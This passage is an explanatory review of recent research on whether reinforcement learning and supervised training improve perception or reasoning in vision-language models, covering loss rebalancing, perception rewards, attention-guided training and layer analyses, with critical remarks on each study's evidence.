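Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B on 2,000 examples of each puzzle. Each target response combined the correct transcription with reasoning from a text model, Qwen3-32B. Before training, both vision-language models scored near zero on perception and reasoning. On Sudoku, supervised training raised Qwen3-VL's reasoning accuracy by 43.6 points and its perception accuracy by 9.8. InternVL3.5 gained 44.8 points in reasoning and 0.2 in perception.

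The strict scoring probably hides some progress in perception. If a model reads each of the 81 cells correctly 95% of the time, it will transcribe only about 2% of grids without an error. At 99% per cell, it will transcribe 44%. InternVL may therefore have learned to read digits much better without a matching rise in its score. But a Sudoku solver needs the whole grid, so the remaining errors still matter.

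The researchers suspected that perception improved less because it takes up so little of the text. The transcription made up 2.2% of the tokens in graph coloring and 2.5% in Sudoku, and the ordinary supervised loss gives every token the same weight. For Qwen on graph coloring, the transcription contributed just 1.3% of the loss. To test this explanation, they averaged the loss separately over the two parts:

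L = λ × (average loss on perception tokens) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on reasoning tokens)

Ordinary training on graph coloring corresponds to λ = 0.022. At λ = 0.2, each perception token counts about nine times as much as in ordinary training, and each reasoning token about a fifth less. Raising λ improved perception but weakened reasoning, and a moderate value gave the best end-to-end accuracy. A second method, NGDiff, recalculates λ for every batch so that neither perception nor reasoning dominates the update. The table gives end-to-end accuracy.

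| Supervised training | Qwen, coloring | InternVL, coloring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed λ | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| NGDiff | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

The largest gain was 18.2 points, for InternVL on Sudoku. Rebalancing helped in all four cases without any new data, so the small share of perception tokens was very likely a cause of the problem here. But these runs made only about two passes over the examples, so longer training with the standard loss might have closed some of the gap. The imbalance is also unusually severe. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which perception made up 12% to 18% of the tokens in a model's own responses.

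### Why the final answer is a weak signal for perception

In reinforcement learning, the same rebalancing made the models worse. At λ = 0.5, Qwen's perception accuracy on graph coloring was 2.2%, compared with 22.6% after standard reinforcement learning. This is probably because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, so training penalizes a correct reading of the image when faulty reasoning follows it. Giving the perception tokens more weight increases that mistaken penalty.

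In 2,500 rollouts per setting, Wu and colleagues found that the reward had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning and 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because a perception error could also count as a reasoning error. For this test, they counted reasoning as correct if it solved the puzzle as the model had transcribed it, and a misread Sudoku grid often has no solution.

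They then added a reward for perception:

R = α × (1 if the transcription is correct) + (1 − α) × (1 if the final answer is correct)

| Reinforcement learning | Qwen, coloring | InternVL, coloring | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Reward for the answer only | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| With the best perception reward | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |

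Accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points in three settings and fell by 1.6 in the fourth. Each kind of puzzle had only 500 test examples, so a two-point change could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated one Sudoku run with a perception reward five times, accuracy averaged 54.7%, which suggests that the 6.0-point gain was partly luck. The evidence for the perception reward is weaker than the evidence for rebalancing the supervised loss.

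Tasks other than such puzzles usually have no stored transcription to compare with the model's. On graph coloring, using Gemini 3 Flash's transcription as the standard raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.2 points. A check that needed no reference transcription, rewarding a transcription if the model could solve the puzzle from it without the picture, brought no gain.

The gains on ordinary images were smaller. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on a general set of visual questions. With NGDiff, the model scored 64.5% on HallusionBench, a test of false claims about images, compared with 61.2% with the standard supervised loss. NGDiff also added 1.3 points on MMMU-Pro but nothing on the image-heavy parts of MathVerse. In reinforcement learning, using a larger Qwen model to judge the perception added 1.3 points on MathVerse, 0.9 on MMMU-Pro and nothing on HallusionBench.

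A perception reward for the whole response still doesn't identify which words are wrong. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a separate model, Perceval, to check each claim about an image against the image and list the false ones. During GRPO, their method lowers the advantage of every token in a false claim from A to A − α|A|, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a misreading in one of the successful triangle rollouts would get an advantage of +0.65 instead of +1.29, and one in a failed rollout would get −1.16 instead of −0.77. The misreading in the successful rollout is therefore still reinforced, but less strongly.

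A three-billion-parameter model trained with Perceval scored higher than one trained with plain GRPO, by about 4% on visual search, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception-heavy tests. Min and colleagues applied Perceval only to perception questions during training, so the improvement in mathematics suggests that reading images better can help with reasoning problems too.

### Which errors could better perception fix?

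Yang and colleagues also used the role swaps in *Perception or Reasoning?* to measure what limits a model on ordinary benchmarks. Perceptual headroom is the share of a model's failures that it fixes when given a stronger model's description. Reasoning headroom is the share that a stronger model fixes when it reasons from the original model's description. A question can count towards both. The stronger models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the describing model was not given the question.

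| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B, perceptual | Qwen3-VL-2B, reasoning | Gemma-3-27B, perceptual | Gemma-3-27B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 43% | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| MathVista | 24% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| MathVerse | 21% | 34% | 19% | 23% |
| MathVision | 22% | 43% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU | 41% | 64% | 47% | 54% |

On MathVision, better reasoning would help the small Qwen model most, while Gemma would gain slightly more from better perception than from better reasoning. The bottleneck on a benchmark can therefore differ between models.

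The method probably favors perception a little. A failure counts as perceptual if the model succeeds with a description from either of two stronger models, with or without the image, which gives up to four chances, compared with two for reasoning. The researchers also used only 200 questions per benchmark, so for a model with few failures, a difference of several percentage points can be just a few questions. However, models answering from their own descriptions scored only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower, on average, than when they saw the image, so the descriptions kept most of what the models could see.

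Yang and colleagues then compared headroom with the relative gain from reinforcement learning. Gains were smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom and larger on those where better reasoning could fix more of the recoverable failures. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes better use of the room for improvement in reasoning than in perception.

This is weaker evidence than the puzzle experiments because one benchmark, MathVision, strongly affects the trend. It had the lowest perceptual headroom of the seven benchmarks used in training experiments, and GRPO improved the 2B model's score on it by 34% and the 4B model's by 22%. Scores on the other six improved by no more than about 11%, and those gains were almost unrelated to perceptual headroom. MathVision's low starting scores also make its relative gains look large.

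Their remedy is to train the model's attention directly. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every earlier token, including the visual ones. The method, called GRAD, adds a step to GRPO:

1. Among the rollouts for a question, it picks the one with the highest reward, or the shortest of these if there is a tie.
2. It records how that rollout's attention was distributed over the image.
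3. It moves the attention of each below-average rollout towards this pattern, with a stronger push for lower advantages.

The added loss is the average of max(−Aᵢ, 0) × D(pᵢ, p_best), where Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage, pᵢ and p_best are the two attention patterns, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much they differ.

| Training | 2B, average | 2B, PerceptionBench | 4B, average | 4B, PerceptionBench |
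|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 22.7 | 54.6 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 21.3 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| GRPO with a perception reward | 47.9 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 29.1 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 24.4 | 59.5 | 27.9 |

Averaged over all seven benchmarks, GRAD beat GRPO by 2.9 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger, though each result comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues used a random rollout as the target instead of the best one, the 2B average fell to 45.5, lower than with plain GRPO. The best rollout is evidently a better target than a random one, even though a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model looked in the right place.

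### Which layers does reinforcement learning change?

In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for the effect of reinforcement learning inside the language model. They first mapped what the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B do. To find where the model uses visual information, they took pairs of images that differed in one detail, such as a printed word, and swapped the visual tokens at a single layer. If the answer changed, the model was still using visual information at that layer. To find where it reasons, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy fell on text-only math problems. Recognizing objects depended mostly on the early layers, reading and counting on the early and middle ones, and reasoning on the late ones.

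The researchers then compared three models, OpenMMReasoner, ReVisual-R1 and MMR1, before and after reinforcement learning. In all three, the reasoning tokens attended more to the image after training, mainly in the middle and late layers. In those layers, the weight changes from reinforcement learning were also concentrated in fewer directions than the changes from supervised training.

To see what these changes did, Li and colleagues used three measures:

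- Vision is the share of general questions that the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black square in its place.
- Vision-to-reasoning alignment is the share of visual mathematics questions it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description.
- Reasoning is its accuracy on text mathematics.

Reinforcement learning lowered the vision score by five points in two of the models and raised it by six in the third. When the researchers copied only the middle and late layers from the final model into the supervised one, alignment rose by three to five points and reasoning by one to four, but vision fell by five points in one model and seven in another. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests that each test had about 100 questions. If so, most of these differences could be due to chance.

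The researchers also claim that the gains from reinforcement learning require changes to the middle and late layers. To test this, they repeated the training with one third of the layers frozen.

| Training | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 34.0 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| RL, all layers trained | 33.0 | 29.0 | 34.0 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
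| RL, early layers frozen | 35.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| RL, middle layers frozen | 25.0 | 29.0 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| RL, late layers frozen | 30.0 | 27.0 | 34.0 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

The table doesn't support the claim about the late layers. With those layers frozen, reasoning still improved from 26 to 34, the same as with every layer trained. Alignment rose to 27, compared with 29 after full training. MathVista was only 0.2 points lower than after full training, and MathVision was higher. MathVerse was 2.8 points lower, but freezing the early layers lowered it even more.

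The evidence about the middle layers is mixed. Freezing them removed the small gain on MathVista and lowered the vision score by eight points, but gave the best reasoning score. The runs were very small, with one question per batch on each processor and four rollouts per question. Full reinforcement learning also lowered the MathVision score by more than four points. This experiment may be too noisy to show which layers are necessary.

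### Does reinforcement learning improve the encoder?

*RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the studies above. It reports that reinforcement learning improves the image encoder itself and has its largest advantage over supervised training on visual tasks.

Most of their experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which differs from the reinforcement learning in GRPO. The model doesn't generate its own attempts during training. Each example has an image, a question, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and the loss is

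L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ] )

Here π is the model's probability for a response, π₀ is the probability before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In one pair, both responses mention a window's curtains, but one describes them as floral and the other as white. The model can learn to prefer the correct description consistently only by using the visual details of the curtains, so this kind of training may teach perception more directly than rewarding the correct answer to a geometry problem.

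Song and colleagues built models from Qwen2.5 language models and separate image encoders, then trained copies on 20,000 examples with either DPO or supervised training. With one of the encoders, the DPO model scored 4.2 points higher than the supervised model on charts and text in images, and 2.4 points higher on other vision-heavy tests. The difference was marginal on tests that rely more on knowledge. DPO also used rejected responses, which supervised training did not, and the researchers acknowledge that a fairer comparison would give both methods the same information.

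The researchers ran a smaller test with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with each method. They then detached and froze the vision encoder and trained simple classifiers on its output to name objects in ImageNet photographs and label the parts of a scene.

| Training | Charts and text | Other vision-heavy tests | Knowledge | ImageNet | Scene labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.0 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 52.01 | 33.71 |
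| GRPO | 73.3 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 53.94 | 35.54 |

The encoder from the GRPO model was about two points better on both tasks. But the comparison has no scores for the original model, so GRPO may have improved the encoder, or supervised training may have damaged it.

Another experiment does include the original encoder. The researchers trained the SigLIP 2 encoder together with a language model on about three million supervised examples, then on 20,000 examples using either more supervised training or DPO. They then froze the encoder and attached it to a new language model. The new model averaged 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with the supervised version and 55.6 with the DPO version. So training can improve an encoder, but supervised training alone produced about two-thirds of the DPO version's gain over the original.

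These results are compatible with the others because the studies measure different things. Song and colleagues compare the condition of the encoder after each type of training. Wu and colleagues compare how much perception and reasoning improve under a given method, and their perception score covers everything from the encoder to the written transcription. In the triangle example, a better encoder might detect a faint tick mark that the old one missed, but the language model could still connect the mark to the wrong side. The puzzle experiments would count that as a perception error. Li and colleagues look mainly at the layers of the language model and at whether the image changes the final answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore be better for perception than supervised training and still improve reasoning more than it improves perception.

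Naming the main object in a photograph also doesn't require the precise reading needed for a Sudoku grid or a geometry diagram, so the encoder tests by Song and colleagues don't show whether reinforcement learning improves that kind of reading.

### When long reasoning drifts from the image

A long reasoning trace can reduce the share of the model's attention that goes to the image. If a context started with 256 visual tokens and a 50-token question, and the model spread its attention evenly, the image would get 84% of it at first and 11% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Real attention isn't even, and a falling share isn't always harmful, since the model may already have written down the facts it needs. But if it wrote them down incorrectly, it may keep reasoning from its own text without checking the image again.

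*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. On five perception tests, the reasoning models hallucinated more. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the wording of the question. In the examples shown, attention to the image fell further as the reasoning traces became longer. In one case, a model reasoned at length about a photograph and wrongly concluded that a shoe was already tied.

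The training method seems to affect how well models perceive images. On a mixed set of 500 perception questions, two seven-billion-parameter models with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning scored 55.7% and 59.2%. Four models trained with reinforcement learning alone scored between 60.3% and 63.3%. The first two also wrote longer responses, averaging 163 and 188 tokens compared with 90 to 140. Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches rigid, redundant reasoning. But they compared existing models trained on different data, and they describe their conclusions as observational.

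They also made a model reason for longer or shorter without retraining it. They calculated the average difference between its internal activations during long and short responses, then added or subtracted a small multiple of that difference as it wrote. As reasoning lengthened, accuracy generally rose and then fell. MathVista benefited from longer reasoning than the perception tests did, which also fits Virgo's slight losses on easy questions. Removing all content from the reasoning lowered accuracy on both kinds of test, so some reasoning helps even with perception.

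This is better evidence that length itself matters, but it isn't conclusive. Hard questions tend to produce long responses, so the adjustment may have changed more than length. The tests also covered at most about 600 tokens, far fewer than the longest traces that slow-thinking models write.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, cite *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) for a similar finding, that overly long traces gradually weaken attention to the image and lead to hallucinations. They train a model to choose between reasoning in words and generating special tokens that represent an edited view of the image, such as an enlarged region. Their model performed about as well as models that use external image tools, while processing 1.7 to 3.6 times as much in the same time.

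Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models attended less to the image than the original models did. Li and colleagues found that attention to the image increased during reinforcement learning, in models that had already been through supervised training. The two findings are compatible. Supervised training on long traces may reduce attention to the image and reinforcement learning may then restore some of it, but neither study measured the same model before supervised training, after it, and after reinforcement learning.

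### Training a model when to think

*ThinkWise* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason at length only when they seem to be using the image. For each rollout, it measures the attention in the middle layers from the early part of the response to the visual tokens. A rollout counts as visually weak if this attention is well below its group's average, and as visually strong otherwise.

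They then add a reward that depends on this label, on whether the answer is correct, and on how the rollout's length compares with the group average:

| Attention to the image | Answer | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Correct | Rewards shorter reasoning |
| Strong | Wrong | Rewards longer reasoning, especially on hard questions |
| Weak | Correct | Penalizes longer reasoning |
| Weak | Wrong | None |

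Suppose three of eight rollouts solve the triangle question, so its difficulty is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. A wrong rollout with strong attention and twice the average length would get a length reward of 0.625, while a correct one of the same length would get −1. The length reward has a weight of only 0.1 in the total, so a correct answer still gets a much higher total reward than a long wrong one. A separate perception reward, also weighted at 0.1, favors correct rollouts that attend more to the image.

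The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 38,000 questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. The averages below come from their results.

| Training | 3B, accuracy | 3B, tokens | 7B, accuracy | 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 45.7 | 338 | 55.5 | 372 |
| ThinkWise | 50.2 | 229 | 58.8 | 310 |
| ThinkWise without the length reward | 49.4 | 302 | 57.9 | 366 |
| ThinkWise without the perception reward | 45.9 | 338 | 55.8 | 318 |

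ThinkWise was more accurate than GRPO and gave shorter responses. Most of the gain in accuracy came from rewarding attention to the image. Without that reward, accuracy fell almost to the level of plain GRPO. Removing the length reward lowered accuracy by less than one point, so learning when to think mainly saved tokens.

Over half of the 3B model's gain also came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 56.1% to 76.6%. That fits with better perception, but it means the average overstates the gain on most reasoning tests. The score on MathVision, for example, rose by only 1.6 points.

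The comparison with GRPO is more reliable than the comparisons with other released models. The untrained 7B model scored 10.6% on MathVision in this evaluation, but its published score is 25.1%, so many responses may have failed because of their format or the scoring method. Whether ThinkWise shortened responses also depended on the algorithm. With two other reinforcement learning algorithms, it raised average accuracy but made responses 11% and 34% longer.

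Zhou and colleagues also classified 200 errors from each model they compared. With ThinkWise, the share of perception errors was 8.4 percentage points lower, and the share of errors from long reasoning that had drifted from the image was 6.1 points lower. The share of reasoning and calculation errors was higher, as it would be if the model had fixed some of its visual mistakes and nothing else had changed.

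ThinkWise acknowledges that attention is only a rough guide to perception, because a model can attend to the right part of a diagram and still misread it. The paper also measures attention only near the start of a response, so it can't detect a model that attends to the image at first but stops a thousand tokens later.
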